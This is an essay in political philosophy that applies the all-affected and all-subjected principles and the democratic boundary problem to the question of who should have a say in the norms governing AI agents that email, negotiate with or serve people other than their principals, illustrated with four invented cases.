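# All-affected and all-subjected principles and the people AI agents deal with

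## AI agents, the people they deal with, and the question of who gets a say

The all-affected and all-subjected principles are two answers from democratic theory to the question of who should take part in a decision. Under the first, people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests, and under the second, they should have a say in making rules they would be subject to. Philosophers developed both mainly with states in mind, and they debate them using examples such as emigrants who want to vote back home or a nuclear power station close to a border. The same question now arises with AI agents, which write to people, bargain with them and buy from them on somebody else's behalf. Those people mostly have no part in deciding how the agents may behave.

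### Agents and counterparties

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, to carry out a task someone has given it. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The deployer is the business or person that sets up and runs the agent. A company that runs its own sales agent is both deployer and principal. A counterparty is a person, other than the principal, whom the agent contacts, negotiates with or transacts with.

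Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco, is a principal in this sense. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks and save money*, from November 2026, she describes handing her online returns to Fo, an agent from a platform named Wajo, and getting $250 back. Fo also booked an appointment with her electric company, which she says saved her about 40 minutes. Wajo is the deployer. The counterparties are the sellers on Poshmark and Etsy, two online marketplaces, and whoever arranges appointments at the electric company. None of them chose Fo, but it affected them. Roszak used to skip such returns because they were a nuisance, so sellers now refund money they would once have kept, though they may well have owed it all along.

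Such dealings have quickly become common. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, in the six weeks since its release, and that a quarter of them used it daily. Muse can browse the web, send emails and book travel, but people use it mainly to shop, and the average purchase is over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). In November Meta began to let paying subscribers have Muse telephone American businesses. Google's Gemini already waits on hold, works through phone menus and talks to staff (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Grok Bot, a rival, can call private individuals who consent, but a restaurant that publishes its phone number has not consented in any comparable way to calls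 from software.

In *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?*, Wilson (2026) treats AI agents as customers for firms to prepare for, since firms have built their websites to persuade human visitors and must now serve agents as well. This is a fair account of a large retailer's position, but it fits a private seller or a receptionist less well.

### Where the norms come from

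An agent conduct norm is a standard for how agents are to behave. Such norms come in four layers, according to who writes them.

A developer specification is a document in which the company that trains a model sets out how the model should behave, whoever uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish one.

Deployers give an agent instructions to fit it to a particular job. A car dealer might instruct its buying agent never to pay more than a certain price or reveal that limit. Deployers have little reason to publish such instructions, so a counterparty usually has to guess them from what the agent does.

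Platform and protocol rules apply to the channel an agent works through. One such channel is Hai Call, a service still in testing that lets several companies' assistants make phone calls. *Hai AI phone call assistant* (Foroudian, 2026) reports that the agent identifies itself as an AI on every call. A more ambitious example is the Personal Agent Protocol, a shared standard that lets companies set rules for the agents that deal with them. For instance, a hotel might let any agent search its rooms but require the user's approval before an agent books one.

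State law is the outermost layer, and it can place duties on people other than those who build and run agents. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, a blog post about Muse's phone calls, Loosemore (2026) worries that Britain's Equality Act 2010, which requires services to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, might oblige a service to accept a call from a customer's agent. No court ruling supports this reading.

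### Four cases

The four people in these examples are invented. The first, Ana, keeps the books for a small joinery firm. On Tuesday she opens an email from an AI sales agent working for a payroll software company she has never heard of. The email mentions a job advert her firm posted the week before, proposes a call on Thursday, and is signed with a human first name. Ana deletes it after about a minute, and the agent writes again two days later.

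Ben has advertised his nine-year-old hatchback for $6,400. The most serious reply comes from an AI agent acting for a buyer whose name he does not learn. It offers $5,100, attaches listings for six cheaper cars, and answers each of his messages within seconds, even at midnight. Ben does not know how high the buyer has authorised it to go, or whether it is also bargaining with the owners of those six cars. He can stop answering and wait for someone else.

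Chloe makes tableware. A restaurant group's purchasing agent asks her for 300 bowls, which would be her largest order of the year. It then sends its terms, which are that the group will pay sixty days after delivery and that any complaint about late payment must go through the agent. She asks for thirty days. The agent replies that the terms are standard and that the order will lapse on Friday unless she accepts them. She has other customers, but none of them orders that much.

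Dev rents a flat that a company manages for his landlord. In the spring, the company replaced its phone line with an AI agent that takes repair requests, answers questions about rent and determines what to pass on to a human. When the boiler fails in November, the agent asks Dev for photographs and then the model number, and classes the fault as non-urgent. Dev has no other way to reach his landlord. He could move out, but he would have to pay a new deposit and spend some weeks searching, and the next landlord might use the same system.

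Exit, meaning the ability to refuse or leave a dealing without losing too much, is easy for Ana, very hard for Dev, and somewhere in between for Ben and Chloe. Before the agent reached any of the four, other people had settled how it would behave, including whether it must disclose that it is an AI, how often it may write to a person who does not answer, whether it may bluff about its ceiling, and when it must hand a case to a human.

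### The boundary problem

One democratic suggestion would be to put such norms to a vote, but someone would first have to decide who may vote. This is the boundary problem, the question of who is entitled to take part in a given collective decision. Theorists call the people entitled to take part as equals the demos. The political theorist Frederick Whelan named the problem in a 1983 paper. His central point is that a group cannot settle by vote who belongs to it, because it would already have to know who may vote on the matter. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius explains in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that if a referendum is to decide who may vote, someone must first say who may vote in the referendum, and a further referendum on that would raise the same question again. Whelan concluded, in a passage that Arrhenius quotes, that "democratic theory cannot itself provide any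 solution" to disputes about boundaries.

This problem arises in ordinary politics. When Stockholm held a local referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, and many people thought that commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too. A prior ballot on whether to include the commuters would not have helped, since its result would probably have depended on whether they could vote in it. Arrhenius does not discuss AI agents, but the same difficulty applies to them. Suppose Meta polled Muse's users on how many times an agent may write to a stranger who has not replied. The users benefit from a persistent agent, while the strangers have to deal with its emails, so the choice of whom to poll would largely determine the result.

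David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, describes two ways of living with the circularity in his chapter of Bowman (2022), *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*. Conservatives keep the existing units because they think any change would replace one arbitrary line with another. Radicals hold that the people a boundary leaves out can always challenge it. Miller accepts neither view. He argues against the conservatives that redrawing boundaries has sometimes made democracy work better, and against the radicals that a demos whose membership is always in dispute may be unable to make coherent decisions over time.

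Arrhenius has a more direct reply, which he first set out in a 2004 draft, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. He separates democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal, for instance an ideal of how to distribute influence justly. Nobody should expect the method to determine its own voters, because who gets to vote should depend on the ideal that led people to adopt the method. This seems right, and if it is, Whelan's circularity rules out only a purely procedural answer. One can still argue for a principle about who has a claim to take part, and the two main candidates are the all-affected and all-subjected principles.

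Miller divides the problem into three questions and thinks that most writers have looked at only one of them. Constituency concerns who is entitled to take part in the decision. Domain concerns where and to whom the decision applies. (Robert Dahl, an earlier theorist, used "domain" for the members of the deciding group.) Scope concerns which issues the deciding body may take up. For example, Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection in the city, but not about health services. Ideally, a group of people makes decisions that apply to them and only to them, on matters that are properly theirs. When that is not the case, one can change who decides, but one can also change where and to whom the decision applies or which issues it covers.

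Miller writes about states and city councils, but his questions also apply to norms for the conduct of AI agents. A suitable test case is the central norm of the Personal Agent Protocol, which requires an agent to keep within the limits that each company sets for it.

The constituency is the eight companies developing the standard, which PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists as Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. No association of consumers, small traders or shop workers is among them. The intended domain is far larger, since the protocol's makers offer it to every company and every personal agent. Companies may stay out, and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption to be uneven, as Osmonbekov reports. But a shop whose customers all send agents may not feel free to refuse for long.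 The norm's scope is access, meaning what an agent may view, change or buy once it has found a company. It lets a hotel shut agents out altogether. It would not help Ben, who is not a company and whose complaint would be about bluffing, which is a question of honesty rather than access.

So the constituency and domain do not match, and Miller's scheme allows more than one way to fix this. The eight companies could bring in representatives of the people who will have to work with the standard. They could instead apply the standard only to their own dealings, shrinking the domain to fit the constituency. Or they could keep to technical matters and leave anything that affects outsiders to a legislature. Only the first option includes counterparties in the group that sets the standard, so anyone who thinks they have a right to be included needs a reason for preferring it.

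Companies make rules every day without polling outsiders, so it may seem odd to speak of a demos for a technical standard. Yet Arrhenius considers any social union, from the family to the world community, a candidate for democratic organisation. The political scientist Archon Fung, whom Miller quotes, holds that people ought to be able to influence organisations whose actions regularly or deeply affect their interests, whether or not those organisations are states. Miller is more cautious. He thinks that rules can be legitimate without being democratic, and that solving the boundary problem partly means asking when democracy is the right answer. But a say can be any form of influence over a decision, from being consulted to having an equal vote, and a counterparty might have a good claim to some forms and not others.

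### Why the two principles seem to part

Vuko Andrić, in another chapter of Bowman, gives both principles a strict form. On his version of the all-affected principle, people ought to have a right to take part in making a democratic decision if, and only if, it affects them. On his version of the all-subjected principle, the test is whether they are subject to the decision. The "only if" excludes people who don't meet the test, whereas other writers claim only that those who meet it should be entitled to participate.

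The two principles very often pick out the same people. Under both, it was wrong to exclude women from the vote, as Miller points out, since parliaments made laws that women had to obey and that deeply affected their interests. The principles pick out different people when a rule binds one person and its consequences fall on another. Arrhenius gives the example of Swedish law on the maintenance of nuclear plants, which does not bind the Danes, although there were plants on Sweden's south coast, just across the water from Copenhagen. He concludes that a principle that counts only people who are legally bound is too narrow.

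Counterparties seem to be in much the same position as the Danes. A norm on how often a sales agent may write to a stranger binds the agent and the company that runs it. It requires nothing of Ana, though it affects how she spends her mornings. A norm against bluffing would bind the buyer's agent and affect the price of Ben's car. Ana and Ben therefore appear to have a claim to a say in these norms on the all-affected principle, but not on the all-subjected principle, because they are not norm-subjects, the people or things that a rule requires to act in a certain way. Read literally, the all-subjected principle might even favour the agent over Ana. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, also in Bowman, consider whether AI systems could belong to a demos, and they are uncertain whether any will ever meet the conditions. The people who build and run agents have a more plausible claim,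 and they already write most of the norms.

The contrast is less clear than it looks. Having an interest at stake may not be enough to justify a say. Miller observes that job applicants have a great deal riding on the appointment, yet no one thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Counterparties may also be subject to rules in some cases. Suppose the management company has instructed its agent to treat no fault as urgent without a photograph. The instruction is addressed to the agent, but Dev has to take the photograph or go without heating, so for him it works much like a rule for tenants. And if the Equality Act turned out to require services to take agents' calls, as Loosemore fears, a law about dealings with agents would bind the people who answer the phone.

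## What it means to be affected by a decision

The all-affected principle gives Ana and Ben a claim only if a minute lost to an email, or a lower price for a car, is the right kind of effect. Angell and Huseby (2020) list two questions that anyone stating the principle in full must answer. The first is whether it covers every interest or only especially significant ones. The second is whether a decision must actually affect the interest, or whether a probable or merely possible effect is enough. The standard treatment of the second question is Robert Goodin's 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*.

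### Goodin's argument

Goodin looks for a principle for deciding who makes up the electorate. Someone who accepts Whelan's circularity might conclude that democratic theory offers no such principle, so one electorate is as democratic as another. Rhodesia and the Soviet Union would then count as democracies, as long as the people they let into power voted among themselves, which Goodin and most other theorists find unacceptable.

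Goodin starts from the groups that people already allow to decide things together, most of which share a territory, a history or a nationality. He thinks this makes sense because neighbours and compatriots constantly affect one another. But people can share a territory without having much to do with each other, and can have a great deal to do with people far away. So territory and history are only rough signs of the interlocking interests that justify letting a group decide together. In a later paper, a chapter of Bowman, he adds that living close together used to make people's dealings more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain, and that globalisation now produces such dealings at a distance. AI agents, which he does not mention, are a good example, since a buying agent can bargain with Ben as easily from another continent as from the next street.

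Interlocking interests may not be enough to make people a demos. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller (2020) argues that a demos should also be a group likely to develop solidarity and to treat its members as political equals. People can have interlocking interests without any solidarity, as buyers and sellers often do.

If interests are what matter, including only the people a law binds is not enough. In Goodin's example, a government's fishing quota binds only that country's fishermen but affects everyone who fishes. He therefore arrives at the all-affected principle, which leaves the question of who counts as affected.

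Goodin objects that defining the electorate as those whom a decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. Suppose an online car market that has so far kept buying agents out must now let them bargain with either private sellers or dealers, and neither group wants to deal with them. If only the private sellers vote, they will send the agents to the dealers, and the decision will affect only the dealers, who had no vote. If only the dealers vote, the reverse happens, so nobody can identify the right electorate until the vote is over.

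Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, describes the same structure with two groups, A and B, and says that intuitively both should take part whichever option wins. That suggests including everyone whom any option under consideration would affect. Goodin goes further, because somebody chose which options to consider. The options for the car market could also have included keeping the agents out, charging them a fee or making them reveal their price limits. The people whom those options would affect had an interest in whether the options were considered, so the principle has to apply to setting the agenda as well.

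Goodin gives a say to anyone whom any possible decision, from any possible agenda, might affect. That includes almost everyone because, as Lagerspetz points out, a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could always have gone to something else. Goodin accepts that, in principle, this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He grants that nobody could run such a system, but regards it as an ideal that real institutions should come as close to as they can.

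### Actual, probable and possible effects

The versions of the principle are easiest to compare when applied to a single norm. Suppose the payroll company that wrote to Ana currently lets its sales agent send one follow-up email to a stranger who has not replied, and is deciding whether to allow four.

On the actual version, a person has a claim if and only if the option chosen makes her better or worse off than she was before. Ana has a claim if the company goes from one email to four, because she will get three more, but not if it stays at one. A bookkeeper whom no agent has contacted has a claim only if the emails later arrive. The company therefore could not list the participants in advance.

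Arrhenius defends a different version, on which a person has a claim if and only if the options differ in value for her. Suppose policy 1 gives group X 10 units of whatever matters and takes 10 from group Y, while policy 2 gives X 5 and leaves Y at 0. Policy 2 has no effect on Y relative to the status quo, but Y has 10 units at stake in the choice, whichever policy is chosen, and so should have some influence over it. Ana likewise has three emails at stake whatever the company decides. Arrhenius concludes that theorists are wrong to think they must choose between the actual version and including everybody.

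This removes the circularity for a fixed agenda. It does not settle who should set the agenda, and a company that wanted to keep people out of a decision could offer only options that make no difference to them. Arrhenius could reply that setting the agenda is a separate decision with its own stakes, and he counts control over the agenda as a kind of influence. But far more options are open at that stage, which gives far more people a stake in the decision.

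Under the possible version, a person has a claim if and only if some option on some possible agenda would affect her interests. The bookkeeper whom no agent has contacted therefore has the same claim as Ana. People without email also have a claim, because the company might switch to phone calls, and so do people looking for sales jobs, because the company might replace the agent with staff.

The probable version requires that some such decision would probably affect her. Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, reports that this is the only narrowing Goodin finds convincing, and that Goodin still expects the resulting electorate to be very large. Whether this version includes people whom no agent has contacted depends partly on who is deciding. Suppose the payroll company's agent writes to 10,000 bookkeepers a week, picked at random from two million.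 Each bookkeeper has a 0.5% chance of hearing from it in a given week and about a 23% chance over a year, so its norms for emails will probably not affect her that year. But if twenty companies do the same, she has a more than 99% chance of hearing from at least one of them within the year. She would then have a claim to a say in a rule for all twenty, though not in one company's instructions.

Arrhenius would also count probabilities, but he would scale a person's influence to the chance that she has something at stake. He says this leaves the vast majority of people with little or no influence over most decisions. The bookkeeper would have a small say in the payroll company's instructions rather than none.

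### Pandora's box and the butterfly effect

In 1970 Robert Dahl proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government, and called this "very likely the best general principle of inclusion that you are likely to find". Four pages later he suspected he had opened Pandora's box. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to take part in US elections because American politics had profound consequences for them. Dahl asked readers not to dismiss this as absurd, but Goodin, who quotes the passage in Bowman, thinks the suggestion clearly troubled him.

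*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes other worries that Dahl had. People in one city might have to vote on education but not on zoning, depending on which affected them, and people who paid more tax might claim more of a say.

Nancy Fraser, a critical theorist, objects that the all-affected principle succumbs to a "butterfly effect", in which everything affects everyone. For example, an agent that talks Ben down by $500 leaves him with $500 less to spend, which affects shopkeepers who have never heard of either of them. This is partly why Fraser prefers the all-subjected principle.

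Dahl's case and Fraser's complaint raise different difficulties. Fraser is worried about effects too slight or remote to matter, which a threshold might exclude. Dahl's friend was talking about effects large enough to pass any sensible threshold, so if his claim still seems strange, the reason is something other than their size.

### A threshold of significance

Most defenders of the principle want a threshold. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, counts only essential interests, which he takes to be interests in self-determination and self-development, and makes people's claims proportional to how far a decision affects those interests. He thinks Goodin's conclusion seems absurd only because it assumes that every effect entitles people to the same thing. Carol Gould, in a chapter of Fung and Gray (2024), *Taming Economic Power*, sets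 a stricter test. She argues that people have a right to democratic input when a decision may seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights, by which she means the conditions for any human activity at all. The input need not be an equal vote, but decision-makers must hear from the people concerned rather than imagine what they need.

Neither Gould nor Warren discusses AI agents, but the four cases are fairly clear under Gould's test. A rule that leaves Dev without heating in November probably meets it. Chloe's sixty-day terms would meet it only if the delay threatened her livelihood, though Warren might count them anyway because they affect how much control she has over her own business. Ben's price and Ana's minute meet neither test.

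That may be the right result for one email, but it is harder to accept for a million. If a million people each lose a minute, the total is nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. If the threshold applies to each person separately, none of them has a claim, however many there are. Lowering the threshold until Ana qualifies would bring back many of the people it was meant to exclude.

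A threshold for how strongly a decision must affect people can rule some of them out, but passing it does not show that a person should take part in the decision. Miller's job applicants, and the employees he mentions whose firms are bidding for a government contract, have a great deal at stake but no claim to take part. Similarly, the suitors in Robert Nozick's example should not get a vote on whom a woman marries. Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, allows that only important effects on important interests might count, but still finds that including everyone affected is often counterintuitive.

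The kind of interest matters as well as its size. Lagerspetz thinks that only harms can create rights to participate, and he wants to exclude preferences about how other people live, which theorists call nosy preferences. A man who hates that his neighbours haggle through software would get no say in how they do it, however strongly he felt.

### Whether unaffected voters cancel out

Goodin's reply needs no threshold. He argues that including too many people does no harm. If people vote according to their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote more or less at random and cancel each other out, so the people with something at stake will determine the result. The only concern, then, is leaving people out.

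Lagerspetz illustrates the argument with a thousand people whom a decision affects and a million whom it does not. About half of the million vote each way, but the halves will rarely be exactly equal. If each of the million votes by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides will typically be around 1,000 votes, as large as the whole affected group. The affected thousand would then win about 84% of the time if they were unanimous. If they split 600 to 400, their majority would win only about 58% of the time.

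Lagerspetz notes that people with nothing at stake might stay at home, leaving the thousand to decide the matter. His main objection is that real voters vote instead on trivial or mistaken interests, nosy preferences and old prejudices. If just 50.1% of the million favour one side, its lead of 2,000 votes outweighs even a unanimous thousand. If Goodin were right, a large group could absorb a small one without harming it, provided the small group kept its votes, and demands for autonomy or secession would be pointless. Lagerspetz replies that the small group would then govern itself only as long as the majority happened to have no preferences on the matter.

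This seems decisive, and the problem is worse for counterparties than for his imaginary thousand, because many of the other voters would have opposing interests. In a vote on follow-up emails, the sales firms and their customers might well want more of them. Goodin did not intend his argument to neutralise votes like those, because these voters have something at stake.

### Limiting the decision-makers' power

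If a vote for everyone is impossible, Goodin wants the arrangement closest to it. Lagerspetz doubts that this gives any guidance, because nobody has said how to measure closeness. If all of humanity cannot make a decision, it does not follow that the next largest group should. The reasons against a world vote might also count against a national one. A poll of Muse's users on follow-up emails would support his point. Far more people would have a say than do now, but the strangers whom agents write to could end up worse off.

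Koenig-Archibugi is more hopeful. He argues that we can use the principle to compare institutions by how far they are from the ideal, even if none reaches it, though this assumes the measure that Lagerspetz finds missing. He also argues that the possible version is less expansive than it looks, because earlier decisions restrict what later ones can be about. His main example is child labour policy. People first came to see children's work as a global problem, then the International Labour Organization took the lead on it, then officials and donors designed a project for India, and finally local staff carried it out in villages in Uttar Pradesh. By that last stage few options remained, so the decisions affected fewer people, and researchers could identify those people.

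The layers of agent norms might work in a similar way. If a statute capped follow-ups at one and a platform required agents to identify themselves, the payroll company would have little left to decide except wording and timing, and Ana would have little at stake in those choices. The wide claim to take part would then shift to decisions made by the legislature and the platform, which decide for many more people. Where no such rules exist, the company's agenda stays wide.

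As a fallback, Goodin would restrict what a limited electorate may do. He argues that consistency requires either letting everyone decide everything or confining a smaller group to matters in which its members have a direct interest. For states, he suggests a world body with limited powers that would hear appeals from people harmed by states in which they have no vote. As the next best option, he suggests international law that would oblige states to compensate them.

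When an agent deals with outsiders, its deployer is always acting beyond its own affairs, so a strict limit would let the agent contact only people who had agreed to be contacted. Grok Bot already works roughly this way when it calls private individuals. A consent rule would have prevented the email to Ana and might have stopped the restaurant group's order from reaching Chloe, but it wouldn't help Dev, who has to use the agent to get a repair. An appeal would suit Dev much better, because someone with the power to overrule the agent could reclassify his boiler as urgent that afternoon.

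### Compensation for a minute or a few dollars

Compensation can replace a vote if it is full and certain. In Arrhenius's example, suppose that X decides alone but must compensate Y for any loss. Policy 1 now leaves X with nothing, because X gains 10 and must pay Y 10, while policy 2 still gives X 5. X will therefore choose policy 2 out of self-interest. Y ends up at 0 under either policy, so it has nothing at stake and, on Arrhenius's definition, no claim to take part in the decision.

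This fails for small losses. If Ana's time is worth $30 an hour, the first email cost her 50 cents. A claim form that takes ten minutes would cost her another $5. Like most people, she would not bother to file it, and the payroll company, knowing this, would have no reason to change anything. Lawyers could bring one claim for everyone the agent wrote to, but each person's share would hardly be worth sending.

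An automatic payment would avoid the paperwork. If the agent had to pay 50 cents to every stranger it wrote to, a mailing to 10,000 people would cost $5,000, and the company would probably choose its recipients with more care. But 50 cents is too little for a surgeon and too much for someone who is glad to hear about payroll software. Somebody would have to set a single rate, and because that decision would affect everyone who gets such emails, the boundary problem would come up again.

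It is hard even to say what Ben has lost. Suppose the agent tells him its limit is $5,500, when the buyer has authorised $6,000, and he accepts. Without the lie, he might have got up to $500 more, or the buyer might have chosen one of the six cheaper cars, leaving him with no sale. He was also never entitled to the buyer's highest price. The Poshmark and Etsy sellers who refunded Megan Roszak lost money because of Fo, but if they owed her the refunds, nobody should repay them. A compensation scheme therefore needs an account of what people are entitled to, because showing that something affected them does not settle this. Lagerspetz makes a related point about the principle as a whole, that laws and institutions largely create the interests it is supposed to start from.

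Dev's landlord could easily take something off the rent for each night without heating. Dev would probably accept it, but he would still have no way to get past the agent the next time something broke.

### Who is left out, and who gets more

Most critics complain that the all-affected principle includes too many people, but Lagerspetz points out that it also excludes people. The principle appeals to the idea of self-rule, that people should not be at the mercy of others in matters that concern them. If a thousand people are affected and a million others vote, the thousand do not rule themselves. So the principle has to be that those affected, and nobody else, should take part.

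Taken strictly, this would change democracies a great deal. Most laws affect only some citizens, such as farmers, the elderly or workers in a particular industry, and everyone else would lose their vote on those laws. When norms for agents are being set, it would exclude people who want to speak for others but have no stake of their own, such as a retired lawyer who worries about how letting agents treat tenants. The companies and their users would still have a say, because a rule on follow-up emails affects the payroll company too, probably more than it affects Ana.

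Lagerspetz's second criticism is about equality. If people should have a say because a decision affects their interests, it seems natural to give more say to those it affects more. Older voting systems did this. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, a person could have from 1 to 100 votes, depending on how much tax he paid. Prussia divided its voters into three classes by tax, each choosing a third of the electors, so that the richest 13% to 20% of men could dominate. Lagerspetz calls these systems instruments of class domination, but he thinks they were at least consistent, since people with more property had more to lose from public decisions. Some modern theorists defend weighting votes by stakes, using fairer measures than taxable property. Even so, a company whose sales depend on its agent may well have more at stake in a rule about emails than any one person who receives them.

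Lagerspetz infers that equal votes must rest on something else, and he proposes citizenship. Laws may affect citizens differently, but they concern all citizens equally because a government makes them in the name of all its citizens. Someone who writes to a company about its agent has no such standing. Firms, universities and hospitals often make decisions that affect outsiders, and when they let those people take part, they seldom give them equal votes.

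He keeps a weaker right, the right to be heard. In most settings, he thinks, a person whose life a decision significantly affects has at least some claim to put her view to the people making it. Depending on the case, this could mean a right to get information, to be consulted, to complain or appeal, or sometimes to have the decision reconsidered. Miller comes to a similar view from his doubts about job applicants and contractors. He thinks people can in general demand that a body making a decision give their interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also be able to speak to the body directly, and more rarely they should be part of the body itself.

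This would help Dev, who could show what the photograph rule had done to him and ask for a different one. It would help the bookkeeper whom no agent has contacted less. Lagerspetz notes that in many settings people have to prove that a decision affects them before anyone has to listen to them. She could not do that until the first email arrived, and by then the company would have decided how many more to send.

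## When another person's choice affects you, and when a general norm does

Even if the bookkeeper could prove that the emails would affect her, the payroll company could concede this and reply that it has a right to write to her, just as any person does. If that is correct, it is hard to see how being affected could ever give a counterparty a say.

### Nozick's suitors

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gives the classic statement of this objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, four men have proposed to a woman. Her answer will affect all four, as well as anyone who had hoped to marry one of them, yet nobody thinks that she and the four men should vote on it.

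Nozick adds cases in which people have come to depend on the person deciding. In his telling, the musicians of the Symphony of the Air relied on their conductor, Arturo Toscanini, and most would have had to take worse jobs if he retired, but this gave them no say in whether he did. Similarly, if you lend some people your bus for a year and they arrange their lives around it, they do not get a vote on whether you take it back. In all these cases somebody has the right to make the decision, and Nozick infers that the others have no right to a say in it, though the person deciding may still have to consider them.

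Nozick also argues that some ways of affecting people, such as killing them or stealing from them, violate their rights and are wrong no matter how anyone votes. Other ways are within the rights of the person acting. He doubts that this leaves anything important for the people affected to have a say in.

The argument extends easily to AI agents. A person may write to a stranger about payroll software, or offer a low price for a hatchback without revealing the most he would pay. He may also ask an assistant to do these things, and it is not obvious why the assistant must be human. On this view, Ana has no more say over the email than the suitors have over the marriage.

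A company, though not a person, can also have the right to make choices that affect others without giving them a say. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Anna Stilz notes that Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and faculty combined. If the applicants had a vote on admissions, Harvard would probably have to admit them. Justice limits Harvard's right to choose, so it may not reject people for their race, religion or sex, but within those limits it owes them no say. Stilz concludes that an account of the rights of people and organisations settles who should decide, so the all-affected principle adds little.

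Arrhenius thinks Nozick's example fails as an objection to the principle. He argues that a defender of the principle can give the woman a veto, because whom she marries is such a basic interest of hers, and that the suitors' say need not be a vote. They may plead their case and send flowers and poems, and she may ignore them or tell them to stop. But this gives the suitors very little, since men whom her decision does not affect may do the same. Goodin gives a simpler reply in *Proximity Principle Adieu*. He holds that the principle covers only matters that people should settle by a vote, and that other principles must determine which matters those are. This answers the example, but it also concedes much of what Stilz says.

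Arrhenius's picture of courtship helps show that the payroll company, not Ana, is in the position of the suitors. It wants something from her and keeps writing in the hope of getting it, while she has the right to refuse. Nozick's example supports that right, but it doesn't cover how often a suitor may write or whether he needs permission first. Ben is more like a suitor, since he hopes for a better offer than the buyer owes him.

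### The geo-engineer

Fung and Gray open with a case that supports the opposite conclusion, from Neal Stephenson's 2021 novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire who calls himself T. R. McHooligan builds an enormous gun in Texas and fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get milder weather or escape rising seas, and others get worse storms. Texas does not care and the federal government fails to notice, so other countries send spies and eventually soldiers. Better government in the United States might not help those countries, because Americans could gain from the cooling and vote for it. Under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should have a say.

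The most natural way to distinguish McHooligan from the woman is by their rights, since she is deciding about her own life while he is deciding about everyone's weather. Nozick could agree and still deny anyone a say. He could argue that the project is simply forbidden, because storms that wreck people's houses violate their rights. But the cooling would also save houses from flooding, and a ban on everything that puts other people's property at some risk would rule out cars and power stations. Rights to life and property don't settle how much risk people may impose on each other, or for what benefit, so somebody has to decide. This is an important decision of the kind Nozick doubted would remain once rights were taken into account.

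The harms also differ in kind, since the suitors miss out on something the woman never owed them, whereas people in the path of the storms lose homes they already had. By this test, Ana's minute counts because it was hers, but the extra money Ben hoped for does not. The test has exceptions, though. Nozick also asks whether Thidwick, a moose from a children's book, must obey when the animals living in his antlers vote against his crossing a lake to find more food. Arrhenius is not sure the answer is no. If the animals could think and would die if he crossed, while Thidwick only wanted greener grass, they might deserve a veto even though the antlers are his. Dev's position is similar to the animals', since his landlord owns the flat but Dev is the one without heating.

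Sorting effects by the kind of interest involved works less well. Warren keeps his test of essential interests in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, but Stilz observes that being able to marry the person you love is surely part of your self-development.

*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012) argues that some of these situations seem wrong because of inequality rather than exclusion. That would be another way to distinguish Ben from Ana. Ben probably buys cars about as often as he sells them, so a norm that lets buying agents bluff costs him money when he sells and may save him money when he buys. Ana receives sales emails but sends none. If inequality is her whole complaint, though, sending her fewer emails would resolve it without giving her a say.

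Finally, McHooligan's decision affects billions of people and the woman's only a handful. But what matters is how much a decision affects each person, since a film star's wedding may disappoint millions of admirers without giving any of them a claim. McHooligan's decision affects each person a great deal because it has the combined effect of billions of ordinary ones. Usually it takes many people to change the atmosphere. In Arrhenius's example, if the hair spray that teachers use in Waco, Texas, destroys the ozone layer, it may be the business of Icelanders, though no single can makes any noticeable difference to Iceland. In his earlier draft, Arrhenius writes that Icelanders should have some influence over "decisions of that kind". This wording is reasonable because their complaint is about whether people may use such sprays at all, not about one teacher's use of them.

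### One email and ten a week

The same distinction applies to Nozick's example. Joseph Carens, in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), agrees that the suitors have no say in the woman's choice. But other people had already limited her options through laws and social norms. When Nozick was writing, she could not legally marry another woman, and staying single carried severe legal and social restrictions. One can therefore deny everyone else a say in whom she marries and still think that many people should have a say in marriage law. Similarly, the payroll company might be entitled to send its email under the present norms, while Ana has a claim to help decide what the norms should be.

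How much Ana has at stake depends on whether we consider each decision to send an email or the norm that allows the emails. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her, whatever her weight on other decisions. If ten emails result from ten separate decisions, Ana has a tiny stake in each decision, but she has a larger stake in a single norm that allows all ten.

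The figures in this example are invented. An unwanted email takes Ana 30 seconds on average, less than the first one took, because she soon learns to spot them. A norm that lets agents contact strangers without their consent brings her ten a week, which takes about 4.3 hours a year, worth $130 at $30 an hour. Suppose a decision must take at least an hour of a person's time a year before she has a claim to a say in it. The norm takes more than four times that much, while a single email takes 1/120 of it. A much stricter threshold, such as Gould's test of basic human rights, would still exclude Ana in both cases.

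If agents send 10 million such emails a day, recipients lose about 83,000 hours daily, as much time as 10,000 people spend at work in a day. This total is a good reason to take the norm seriously, but, like the million lost minutes, it doesn't put anyone over the threshold. Ana passes the threshold because the emails keep going to the same people. If each recipient gets ten a week, the 10 million a day go to seven million people, each of whom loses 4.3 hours a year.

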